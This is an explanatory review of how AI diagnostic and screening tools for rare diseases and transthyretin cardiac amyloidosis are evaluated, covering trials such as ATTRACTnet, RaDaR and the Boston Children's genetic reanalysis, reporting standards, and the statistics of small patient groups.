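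*Detecting Transthyretin Cardiac Amyloidosis With Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a prospective trial of ATTRACTnet, a model used to select patients for testing. Its inputs are electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), measurements from echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart), demographic details and diagnosis codes for bone and joint problems that the disease can cause.

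The researchers had already tried the model on old records from the same New York hospital system. The records included 14,585 patients aged 50 and over who had a thickened heart wall and had never had the nuclear scan, according to PACE-CME's *Development, validation, and evaluation of AI model to detect ATTR-CM* (2026). An existing risk score flagged 9,892 of them, more than two thirds. ATTRACTnet also flagged 1,196 of those 9,892, a much more manageable number to test.

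The interim results of the trial cover May 2024 to May 2025:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Flagged by ATTRACTnet | 1,471 |
| Eligible for the trial | 256 |
| Tested for amyloidosis | 50 |
| Confirmed to have ATTR-CM | 24 |
| Started treatment within three months | 21 |

Of the 50 patients tested through the AI screening programme, 48% had transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy (ATTR-CM), compared with 15.3% of the 887 people whom doctors at the same centres had tested in the previous year. The programme excluded anyone whose notes already mentioned a suspicion of ATTR-CM, so doctors might otherwise have missed these patients. The model could have flagged them a median of 345 days earlier, according to Radcliffe Cardiology's *AI Screening Improves ATTR-CM Diagnosis Rates*.

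The 48% reflects whom the trial excluded as well as how the model performed. The trial excluded people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, and people with milder thickening that uncontrolled blood pressure or a narrowed heart valve could explain. Many of them would probably have been false alarms. The trial also excluded people who had already been tested or were too ill.

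The 50 patients tested may also not represent all 256 who were eligible, since both the patient and the treating doctor had to agree to the test. The other 206 did not necessarily refuse, because the trial's registry entry, as Veeva reproduces it, lists an enrolment of 50. But if doctors were more willing to approve the test for patients who seemed likely to have the disease, the share among all 256 would be lower than 48%. With only 50 patients tested, the 48% figure also has a range of 35% to 62% from chance alone.

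A programme with a high PPV can still miss many patients. In development, ATTRACTnet's sensitivity was only 56%, and the trial did not test anyone with a score below the threshold. Over the same period, clinicians tested 854 people in ordinary care and found the disease in about 145 (17.0%), so the programme's 24 cases were a modest addition. Pfizer and Eidos/BridgeBio, which sell drugs for ATTR-CM, funded the study.

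### Following every heart scan at one hospital

A retrospective study reports figures for the first step. In *Artificial Intelligence-based Software for Checking REal-world Echocardiography to ideNtify hidden Cardiac Amyloidosis*, Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues (2025) ran software on a year of echocardiograms from a university hospital in Tokyo to look for any form of cardiac amyloidosis, including ATTR-CM.

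The software analysed 11,454 patients and flagged 569 (5%). Of these, 24 already had an amyloidosis diagnosis, which left 545 possible new cases. Only 42 of these had diagnostic tests as part of their care, and seven of the 42 (16.7%) had the disease.

The conference slides give a much higher PPV of 47%, or 31 of the 66 flagged patients whose status was known. The 31 include 24 previously diagnosed patients as well as the seven new ones. The summary slide wrongly describes the 47% as applying to people without a previous diagnosis. For a doctor deciding whether to test a newly flagged patient, 16.7% is the more relevant figure.

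Even 16.7% may be too high a rate for all 545 people, because the doctors chose whom to test and probably chose the more suspicious cases. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as verification bias. If the rate held, testing everyone would find about 91 people with the disease and give the other 454 an unnecessary work-up.

The number of missed patients is just as uncertain. Of the 10,880 unflagged patients without a known diagnosis, 308 were tested and one had the disease. If the same rate (0.3%) held for all 10,880, there would be about 35 missed cases.

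Testing everyone, whether or not the software flags them, avoids verification bias. In SCAN-MP, a study of Black and Hispanic patients with heart failure, all 534 participants in the analysis had the nuclear scan. According to Consultant360, a medical news site, 8% had ATTR-CM, and a model that used a single echocardiogram view had a sensitivity of 76.7%, a specificity of 89.2% and a PPV of 38.4%. That means it flagged 33 of the 43 patients with the disease and 53 of the 491 without it.

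### When a low predictive value is acceptable

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that a modest PPV is still valuable in screening, because the software only selects people for further tests and does not make the diagnosis. Whether this holds depends on the cost of the next test and the benefit of finding a patient. If B is the benefit of finding one patient, and C is the cost of the next test for each flagged person, including any harm and worry, following up the alarms is worthwhile when

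PPV × B > C, or PPV > C / B.

Suppose finding a patient is worth £20,000. If the next test is a £20 blood test, it is worthwhile when the PPV is above 0.1%. The earlier example, with 112 flagged people per case, meets that threshold and would cost £2,240 for each patient found. If the next test is a £1,000 scan, the PPV has to be above 5%. The same example would then cost £112,000 per patient found, while a programme with a PPV of 16.7% would cost about £6,000.

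The argument is strongest for a disease like ATTR-CM, which has a definitive test and a treatment, but even there the benefit is partly assumed. In the New York trial, 21 of the 24 patients started treatment, but the trial did not establish that they lived longer or felt better as a result. Its researchers call for randomised trials.

The same case is harder to make for RareAlert, because a doctor cannot tell which test to order from an alarm for "some rare disease". Another part of RareLens suggests diagnoses and tests, but it often leaves out the right disease. In the test with physicians, the software flagged 78.4% of the patients with a rare disease, but it both flagged the patient and included the right diagnosis in its first five suggestions for only 52.3%. A doctor who followed its suggestions would therefore have looked for the wrong diseases in a third of the patients it rightly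 flagged.

### Testing in stages and in higher-risk groups

A cheap second test can remove many false alarms before anyone needs an expensive one. Suppose the clinic in the 1-in-2,000 example gives everyone it flags a different test, also with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and then a third. If the tests' errors are independent, the results for the 100 patients and 199,900 healthy people are:

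| Positive on | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 9,995 | 0.9% |
| Two tests | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Three tests | 73 | 25 | 74% |

Only 10,085 people need the second test and 581 the third, but each stage also misses some people who have the disease. Errors in real tests are seldom independent. For instance, a heart thickened by high blood pressure might look abnormal on both an electrocardiogram and an echocardiogram.

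Croon and colleagues tested a two-stage approach in an August 2026 *JAMA* study. One model analyzes an ordinary electrocardiogram, and a second analyzes the echocardiograms of patients flagged by the first. *AI Flags Rare Heart Disease From Basic ECGs* (Yesil, 2026) reports that adding the second stage raised the positive predictive value from 24% to 66% and lowered the sensitivity from 84% to 68%.

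For every 100 patients with ATTR-CM, the electrocardiogram alone would flag 350 people, of whom 84 have the disease and 266 do not. After the echocardiogram, 103 remain, of whom 68 have the disease and 35 do not. The second stage avoids 231 unnecessary nuclear scans but misses 16 more patients. A hospital with few scanners might accept that, but one with spare capacity might prefer to scan all 350. These figures come from existing records. Yale has registered a prospective trial of the two-stage approach with PPV as its main outcome. The trial is expected to finish in December 2026, according to Syfrah, which republishes trial registrations.

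Screening only a higher-risk group raises the PPV without a further test. The model in SCAN-MP has a likelihood ratio of about 7. Among heart-failure patients with a prevalence of 8%, more than one in three of its alarms were correct. At a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one in 280 would be. The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* describes electrocardiogram models for amyloidosis as intended to support referral in patients who already have heart failure, unexplained thickening of the heart or other warning signs.

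Screening only one group of patients misses everyone with the disease outside that group. If half of the people with a disease have heart failure, a programme that screens only heart-failure patients can find at most half of the people with the disease, and a test with 77% sensitivity would find about 38%. The programme would still report 77% sensitivity if it counted only the people it screened.

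## Rare-disease systems used by physicians and on unsolved cases

Software that suggests the right rare disease can help a patient only if a doctor recognises that the suggestion is right and acts on it. Chen and colleagues trained a language model, RaDaR, on published and synthetic cases, and ran a randomised trial to test whether doctors diagnose rare diseases more accurately with it.

### The physician trial

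The researchers recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals through social media in January 2026. All worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology, and their median experience was four years. Each physician received five cases from their own specialty, drawn from a pool of 50 confirmed rare-disease cases at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers cut off each case description before the diagnosis or any decisive test, such as a genetic test.

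The physicians first diagnosed their cases unaided, then tried again with help. One group could search the internet but not use any language model. The other could use the internet and RaDaR.

| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.44 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in every five cases. The margin of error is about 10 points either way.

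The analysis excludes eight physicians who did not finish. If each group started with the planned 42, two dropped out of the control group and six out of the RaDaR group. The RaDaR group would still lead by 11 points even if those two had got every case right and those six had got every case wrong.

The trial compared RaDaR with a search engine, not with a general-purpose language model. Such a model might have helped nearly as much. On patient records from Peking Union, gpt-oss-120b included the right disease in its first five suggestions for 62.1% of patients, compared with 66.9% for RaDaR.

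Reviewers marked leniently, accepting closely related diagnoses as well as the right one, but they did not know which group an answer came from. Chen and colleagues define a correct answer once as the correct final diagnosis and once as a list that includes it. The same rules applied to both groups, so they probably affect the two percentages more than the gap between them.

Physicians were more accurate with RaDaR at every level of experience and in most of the specialties studied. Neurologists may have gained the least. Overall, RaDaR multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5, but the multiplier for neurologists was only 0.35 times that for paediatricians. If the paediatricians' multiplier was close to 2.5, the neurologists gained nothing. However, the difference could be due to chance, and the neurology pool had only ten cases.

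A bigger limitation is that every patient in the trial had a rare disease. The physicians had signed up for a study of rare diseases, so they probably knew to look for one. The trial also could not measure how many needless tests RaDaR would prompt in patients with common conditions.

### Confident mistakes

After each case, the physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the RaDaR group, 65.9% of the wrong answers came with a confidence of 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the control group. Combining these percentages with the accuracy figures gives the number of answers of each kind:

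| Answer | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 (28.0%) | 89 (49.4%) |
| Wrong, high confidence | 39 (19.5%) | 60 (33.3%) |
| Wrong, lower confidence | 105 (52.5%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Total | 200 | 180 |

Doctors made fewer mistakes with RaDaR, but they were confidently wrong in a third of all cases, compared with a fifth without it. Confident errors matter because an unsure doctor is more likely to order another test or refer the patient to a specialist.

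RaDaR seems to have made doctors confident more often without making their confidence a more reliable sign that they were right. Chen and colleagues report that confidence in right answers was similarly high with and without RaDaR. Even if every right answer came with high confidence, only 60% of the confident answers were right in the RaDaR group and 59% in the control group.

The researchers also report a higher "calibration error" with RaDaR, 0.48 compared with 0.39. This is the average gap between a doctor's confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1, and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The measure tends to rise as accuracy approaches 50%, even for a doctor who judges their own ability perfectly. A doctor who is right 28% of the time and always reports 28% confidence has an error of 0.40 (2 × 0.28 × 0.72), while one who is right 49% of the time and always reports 49% has an error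 of 0.50. The trial's figures are close to these, so the increase is only weak evidence that doctors became worse at judging their own accuracy.

The confidence analysis groups cases by whether the doctor was right, not by whether RaDaR was, so it is unclear how many of the 60 confident mistakes came from accepting a wrong suggestion and how many from overlooking a right one. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a known risk. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) describes research by Aranzazu Viñas suggesting that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information shows that it is wrong.

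### A visit-by-visit comparison with doctors

In a separate study, Chen and colleagues tested whether RaDaR could have identified a rare disease before doctors suspected it. They used the records of 113 patients at two Chinese hospitals, Peking Union and Xuanwu. All had a confirmed rare disease that nobody had diagnosed or clearly suspected at their first visit. On average, they had been ill for more than three years before they reached these hospitals, and doctors there took another 5.8 months to suspect the disease.

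RaDaR received each patient's record as it stood at the first visit, then at the second, and so on, and listed up to ten possible diseases each time. The researchers compared when the right disease first appeared on a list with when the record first showed that doctors suspected it. Ordering a test specific to that disease counted as suspicion. For the visit at which suspicion arose, RaDaR received only the notes written beforehand.

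For 69 patients (61.06%), RaDaR listed the disease at an earlier visit than the one where the doctors suspected it. It listed the disease at the same visit for 29 (25.66%) and missed it for 15 (13.27%). On average, it listed the disease 1.87 months before the doctors suspected it.

Chen and colleagues also report that the lead covered 50% of the time patients spent at the hospital before suspicion arose. That figure is the average of each patient's percentage, so halving a wait of two days counts as much as halving a wait of two years. Dividing the average lead by the average wait gives 32%. The lead is about 4% of the whole period since symptoms began, which averaged 46 months. It was more than ten months for five of the 113 patients, and three months or less, or none at all, for 100.

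These leads would have produced earlier diagnoses only if a doctor had picked the right disease from a list of up to ten, ordered a suitable test and received a result. The physician trial suggests that much can go wrong at the first step. Doctors using RaDaR were right in only 49% of cases, although RaDaR's first five suggestions included the right disease for 67% of patients in a larger set of records from the same hospital. The two sets of cases may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only rough.

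The comparison also favours the software. RaDaR got credit for listing a disease in tenth place, whereas the doctors got credit only once they had written down a suspicion or ordered a specific test. A doctor asked to write down ten possibilities at every visit might also have named many of the diseases earlier. And RaDaR had a fresh chance at each visit. Over five visits it could list up to 50 diseases, and the study counted the first correct one, whether or not it stayed on later lists. (The paper is inconsistent about the length of the list, because the methods section says the main results use only the first five suggestions.)

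Some of the information RaDaR used existed only because doctors were already investigating. With each new scan or procedure in the record, the odds that a wrong list would become a right one rose by about 15%. *RareLens* reports a similar dependence on test results in 8,567 cases. Chen and colleagues report that their diagnostic program had the right disease in its first five suggestions for 79.6% of patients at the first visit, and for 96.1% once laboratory and imaging results were available.

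For some patients, though, an early suggestion could have changed what doctors did next. One patient had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum. Blood tests often miss this disorder because its mutation is present in only some of the body's tissues. The doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a biopsy of the affected tissue later supported the diagnosis. They might have ordered the biopsy months earlier if they had acted on RaDaR's suggestion.

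### Unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

All the patients in the RaDaR studies already had a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, of patients whom specialists had not diagnosed. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave 376 unsolved cases to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that can search the scientific literature.

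For each case, the model received the patient's phenotype terms, some background information and a table of genetic variants, places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Most tables included data from both parents. Alan Beggs, one of the researchers, says in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that a patient's raw data may list 500,000 variants, and that removing the common ones leaves several thousand, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic cause and justify it.

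Before a suggestion became a diagnosis, at least two team members reviewed the variant against the standard criteria that clinical laboratories use, and it had to qualify as disease-causing or probably disease-causing. A certified clinical laboratory then confirmed the variant, and the patient's clinical team gave the family the result.

| Patients | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
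| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

Diagnostic yield is the share of examined patients who receive a confirmed diagnosis. Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, meaning someone else had already made them but they were missing from the team's records. They are good evidence that the model can find correct diagnoses, because the team did not know them in advance. But only 11 patients, or 2.9%, received a diagnosis that nobody had made before.

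The team did not measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused, and there is no count of how many the experts rejected. Beggs says that the model usually made two to six suggestions per case, and that sometimes none was right. At that rate, it would have produced roughly 750 to 2,250 suggestions, or 40 to 125 for every confirmed diagnosis. The model also gave confidence scores, which helped the experts choose where to look first, so they may not have spent equal time on each suggestion.

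The model took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). The study did not measure how long the experts took.

The study also had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many of the diagnoses depended on the language model. Researchers keep linking new genes to diseases, and several of the variants were already listed as disease-causing in public databases. A simpler program that checked old cases against those databases might have made some of the same diagnoses.

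In a similar study, *aiDIVA*, Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 4,877 unsolved cases from 2020 or earlier at the University of Tübingen. They updated the information about each variant and scored the variant with a points system that uses no language model. For example, a variant gets one point if a public database lists it as disease-causing and three points if its gene matches four of the patient's findings. An expert then reviewed the 500 highest-scoring cases and solved 45 of them.

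That is one diagnosis for every 11 cases reviewed, compared with one for every 21 in Boston. The Boston cases were probably harder, because many had already been through repeated analysis. The model also made at least one connection that a points system would have difficulty making. In a child with early psychosis, it identified a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22, linked them to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a stretch of DNA was missing, a deletion not listed in the table. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

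The reanalysis also found patients with more than one genetic condition, even though the instructions were to find a single cause. In one case, variants in two genes together explained the patient's muscle and developmental problems. In another, which the team had considered solved and was using as a test, the model found a second cause that the experts had missed.

### Recall on solved cases and yield in unsolved ones

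The Boston team first developed its method on solved cases. In one set of 51, the model identified the correct gene and variant in both runs for 48 cases (94%). The same method then produced a confirmed diagnosis for 4.8% of the unsolved patients.

The two figures differ so much because a test of recall includes only cases that someone has already diagnosed, while an unsolved case may be impossible to diagnose yet. The cause may be a gene that researchers have not linked to disease, a kind of variant that the genetic test cannot detect, or something that isn't genetic.

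Yield is therefore roughly the share of cases that are solvable with current data and knowledge, multiplied by the share of those that the system finds. The Boston model's 4.8% yield could mean that it found 94% of the solvable cases, if about 5% of the 376 were solvable. It could also mean that the model found only a quarter of them, if about 19% were solvable, which would leave most of the solvable cases undiagnosed.

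Boceck and colleagues found that the full version of their software, aiDIVA, ranked the disease-causing variant in its top three for 97.4% of solved cases. Those cases had a definite diagnosis and a cause in a single gene, and the researchers had excluded several kinds of variant that the software could not handle. Among 4,877 unsolved cases, the yield was 45 (0.9%), though it might have been higher if experts had reviewed more than 500 of them. They also warn that language models often give unreliable answers to cases that cannot be solved, instead of identifying them as unsolvable.

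Yield depends heavily on which patients a programme accepts and what other tests it can run. *The undiagnosed rare disease clinic program of Indiana University School of Medicine* reports that a small team solved or "possibly solved" about 25% of its first 100 cases, using extra laboratory methods as well as reanalysis. This yield is about five times Boston's, but it does not show that the methods are five times as good. OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), a customer story that appeared three weeks before the Boston study, credits AI at the hospital with more than 40 diagnoses. That figure is even harder to interpret because the story does not give the number of patients examined.

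Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, gave two language models the intake summaries of 90 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The US network had since diagnosed all 90, so the study measured recall rather than diagnostic yield in unsolved cases.

GPT-4o included the exact diagnosis in its list for 13.3% of the patients, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so for 10.0%. The network's doctors had identified the diagnosis through clinical review for 5.6%. When answers that named the right condition but not its genetic subtype are also counted, the rates are 23.3% for GPT-4o and 16.7% for Llama.

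Shyr and colleagues found GPT-4o's lead over the doctors statistically significant, but they treated the doctors' 5.6% as exact in their test. In a group of 90, that is five patients, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the test result suggests. The models could also list several genetic and non-genetic diseases for each patient, and the study counted an answer as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere in the list.

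Even so, these low scores probably better reflect how AI performs on difficult patients than the Boston team's 94%. They came from incomplete summaries of patients who had typically been ill for more than seven years before their evaluation ended. The Boston model was given a table of each patient's genetic variants, and the team had adjusted its instructions until it did well on solved cases.

### Prospective studies and patient outcomes

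None of these studies measured whether the software improved patient outcomes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that RaDaR's effect on tests, referrals, treatment and health is unknown. They argue that a randomised trial in routine care could take years because eligible patients are scarce and diagnosis is slow. The physician trial is good evidence that RaDaR improves doctors' answers on selected written cases, but only indirect evidence that it would help their patients.

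Prospective studies, which follow patients from the time the software is used, are still uncommon. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children, published up to June 2026. Twelve had a prospective component, and ten compared the AI with clinicians or other experts. Only six were mainly about large language models.

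ThinkRare, already in use at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, scans records and flags children who may need genetic testing. It uses expert-written criteria, not a language model, and does not suggest a particular disease. Spichak reports 21 new diagnoses and a "70% success rate". If that means 70% of the flagged children who were tested received a diagnosis, about 30 were tested. Several hundred thousand children visit the hospital's clinics, so even a high success rate among so few is weak evidence of how many children with rare diseases the software misses.

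The benefit of a diagnosis also varies between patients. ThinkRare flagged a boy named Antony, who learned at age ten that he had Chung-Jansen syndrome, an ultra-rare genetic disorder. The diagnosis gave his family access to school support they had not been able to get before, and tests showed that his brothers and mother had the same condition. Kyra, a patient in the Boston study, had waited almost 20 years to learn that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, which weakens the muscles. There is no cure, but she told ABC News it was "nice to have a name" for it.

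## What an evaluation should report for these patients

QRISK3's C-index was 0.865 for all women but 0.744 for those with the most comorbidity. The researchers found this gap because they divided the patients by Charlson score. Many other teams could do the same with data they already have, but the main reporting standard for prediction models does not explicitly call for it.

### What the standards ask for

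TRIPOD+AI is a reporting standard with a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model, from a short equation to a neural network. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published it in *TRIPOD+AI statement* to replace a 2015 version. Under one item, papers should report performance estimates "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)".

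The checklist mentions neither comorbidity nor disease rarity. The fairness examples in its glossary are age, race or ethnicity, sex or gender, and socioeconomic status. Researchers can decide that patients with several conditions are a key subgroup, but nothing in the wording prompts them to. Collins and colleagues also stress that the checklist covers how to report a study, not how to run one.

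They refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, for judging whether a study's methods could have biased its results. That tool has since been published, and none of its 34 questions mentions comorbidity or rarity either, though several, such as whether the sample was large enough, are relevant to small groups.

Studies of diagnostic accuracy have their own checklist, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study that maps its protocol to the list. TRIPOD-LLM, another version of TRIPOD, covers language models. Researchers follow these guidelines voluntarily unless a journal or funder requires them.

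FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what manufacturers should submit if they want to sell an AI device in the United States. It recommends that the labelling give a confidence interval with every performance estimate and explain how the device performs in important subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, or the place and equipment that produced the data. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a legal summary, adds that manufacturers should plan their subgroup analyses in advance and generally include "disease variables" in them.

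The document lists comorbidities among the characteristics that manufacturers should use to show that their data represent the intended patients. A manufacturer could follow that advice by reporting that 30% of the test patients had diabetes, without reporting how well the device worked for them. The document also suggests disclosing limitations, such as training data that may have included only a few patients with a rare presentation of a disease. Doctors who read that disclosure would know to be careful, but not how often the device is wrong.

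The document is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation", and its recommendations will not be binding even when final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which includes language models. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

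### What published studies report

The clearest evidence on comorbidity comes from Walker and colleagues' review of kidney-failure models. None of the 97 studies tested whether multimorbidity affected performance, although 74 had data on at least one other condition, most often diabetes (65 studies) or high blood pressure (53). The reviewers judged 94% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, in 43 cases partly because the researchers had left out discrimination or calibration, or had checked calibration only with a crude statistical test.

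Reporting on language models has similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that few addressed fairness or bias. Many also described their data incompletely or left out how they had prompted the model. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that reporting was also inadequate in radiology.

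For rare diseases, Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results in their review as at high risk of bias, and no independent group had replicated any of them. These audits used different criteria, so they can't show which field reports best. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system that should make such comparisons easier.

### How little a small group can show

Suppose a system names the right disease for 12 of 20 patients with ultra-rare diseases, or 60%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. One common method, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p for which

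|0.60 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20)

This gives a range of 39% to 78%. The system might be wrong for most of these patients or right for almost four in five. If it had been right for 1,200 of 2,000 patients, also 60%, the range would be 58% to 62%.

Comparing two groups takes even more patients. A study needs about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. If one group has only 20 patients, the study will usually find "no significant difference" even if the system's accuracy is 10 points lower for that group.

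A perfect score on a small test also doesn't rule out a high failure rate. If a system has a failure rate of p, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 3/n. No failures in 20 cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 15%, and no failures in 300 cases with a rate of 1%.

The NHS medication reviewer flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, but by this rule it might still miss up to 1.5% of such patients. Normand and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method, which gives a limit of 1.8%. At that limit, the reviewer would miss 1,800 of every 100,000 patients who need a change.

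There may never be enough patients with an ultra-rare disease to measure a system's failure rate precisely. A country of 60 million people has fewer than 60 patients with any one of these diseases. Even if a system correctly diagnosed 60 out of 60 patients, its failure rate in future patients could still be 5%.

The number of cases can also exaggerate how much evidence there is, because a model's results for patients with the same disease tend to be alike. If each disease has m patients, and ρ is the correlation between results for patients with the same disease, then n patients are worth about

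n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 800 patients, eight per disease and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 178.

Running a model again on the same patients, as the NHS team did, measures how consistent its answers are but does not increase the sample size.

### Ways to get more from small groups

Researchers can oversample a small group, which means including more of its patients than a random sample would contain. In the NHS test set, 8,326 of 200,000 patients (4.2%) met at least one prescribing safety indicator. A random sample of 200 would include about eight of them, so the team selected 100 such patients separately.

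The overall average then needs to be reweighted to match the population. Suppose a system is right for 60 of 100 patients who meet an indicator and for 80 of 100 who do not. The simple average is 70%, but it counts the first group as half the population when it makes up only 4.2%. Weighting each result by the group's true share gives 0.042 × 60% + 0.958 × 80% ≈ 79%.

The corrected average almost completely hides the 60%, so a report needs each group's result as well. The average also depends heavily on the second group, where one more mistake would lower it by almost one percentage point, compared with 0.04 points in the first group.

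Most rare diseases have too few patients to analyse separately, so the usual solution is to pool them. Nguyen and colleagues sorted diseases into three prevalence bands: at least 1 person in 100,000, 1 to 9 in a million, and fewer than 1 in a million. A band can hide large differences between its diseases, and one familiar disease with many cases can dominate it, as neurofibromatosis type 1 did in Phenopacket Store. Reporting results both per patient and per disease makes these problems visible. Diseases of unknown prevalence need their own band.

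A hierarchical model is a compromise between analysing each disease alone and pooling them all. It moves each disease's result towards the average, and moves it furthest where there are fewest patients. In a simple version, the estimate for a disease with x correct answers in n cases is

(x + kμ) / (n + k)

where μ is the average across diseases and k is the number of patients that the average counts for. The model estimates k from the data, and it is small when diseases differ a lot. If μ is 40% and k is 10, a disease with no correct answers in 40 cases gets an estimate of 8%. A disease with no correct answers in two cases gets 33%.

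The 33% is a sensible guess if the disease resembles the others, but it could make a complete failure look like moderate success, so the choice of average matters. With k still at 10, an unseen disease with no correct answers in two cases would get an estimate of 40% from MINT's average for diseases in its training data (47.6%), but 6% from its average for diseases outside that data (7.0%). A report that uses this method should give the raw counts next to the estimates.

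### A minimum report

The evaluations in earlier sections went wrong, or were hard to interpret, in a fairly small number of ways. A report that covered the following points would expose most of them:

- How many patients the researchers tested at each level of comorbidity burden and in each prevalence band, and how many different diseases those patients had.
- The main results for each of these groups, with confidence intervals.
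- The average predicted risk and the observed rate in each group. For predictions over several years, the observed rate should take account of deaths from other causes.
- The number of false alarms for each true case found, at the prevalence where doctors will use the system.
- For a system that lists diagnoses, how often it names at least one of the patient's conditions, what share of them it names, and how often it names the exact set.
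- Separate results for diseases absent from the training data. If nobody outside the company knows what was in those data, cases published after training ended are the best substitute.
- How many patients the researchers excluded, and how many the system gave no answer for, in each group.

Exclusions can change the result of even a careful study. The NHS system was fully correct for 46.9% of the patients evaluated, but the team had excluded 23 of the original 300. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the figure to 43%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 51%.

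Existing standards cover part of this list. TRIPOD+AI calls for confidence intervals, the reasons for leaving out data, and the numbers of patients with and without the outcome. The FDA draft suggests positive predictive value and counts of true and false positives as measures.

Nguyen and colleagues call for test sets divided by prevalence, and Walker and colleagues want kidney-failure models tested in patients with multimorbidity. TRIPOD+AI has no item for exact-set scores, separate results on unseen diseases or the number of unanswered cases. The case for reporting them comes from studies such as *CLIMB* and the tests of MINT, in which the usual measures overstated performance.

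### The report for an invented system

A hypothetical hospital system reads a patient's record, lists the patient's long-term conditions, and estimates the probability that one of them is a rare disease. It raises an alarm when that probability is high. The developers test it on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have a rare disease. They report that it names at least one correct condition for 94% of patients and detects 80% of those with a rare disease. They also report that its predicted rate of rare disease exactly matches the true rate.

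All of that is accurate. Here are the results by number of conditions:

| | 1 condition | 2–3 conditions | 4 or more | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | 7,100 | 2,600 | 600 | 10,300 |
| Excluded for incomplete records | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Tested | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| No answer from the system | 70 | 50 | 50 | 170 |
| At least one condition named | 95% | 94% | 88% (85–91%) | 94% |
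| Average share of conditions named | 95% | 75% | 50% | 88% |
| Exact set named | 90% | 50% | 10% (8–13%) | 76% |
| Predicted rate of rare disease | 4.5% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Actual rate of rare disease | 5% | 5% | 5% (3–7%) | 5% |
| True alarms | 290 | 95 | 15 | 400 |
| False alarms | 140 | 190 | 145 | 475 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the smallest group.

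The share of patients for whom the system names at least one condition barely changes between the groups, because naming a patient's high blood pressure counts as a success even if the system misses a rare disease. The exact-set score falls to 10%, partly because there are more conditions to get right. But the average share of conditions named also falls, from 95% to 50%, so the system is worse at recognising individual conditions in these patients.

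Calibration is perfect overall only because two errors cancel out. The predictions are slightly too low for the 7,000 patients with one condition and more than double what they should be for the 500 with four or more. The high predictions produce many false alarms, so a doctor who follows up alarms in the second group would investigate almost ten people without a rare disease for every one who has it.

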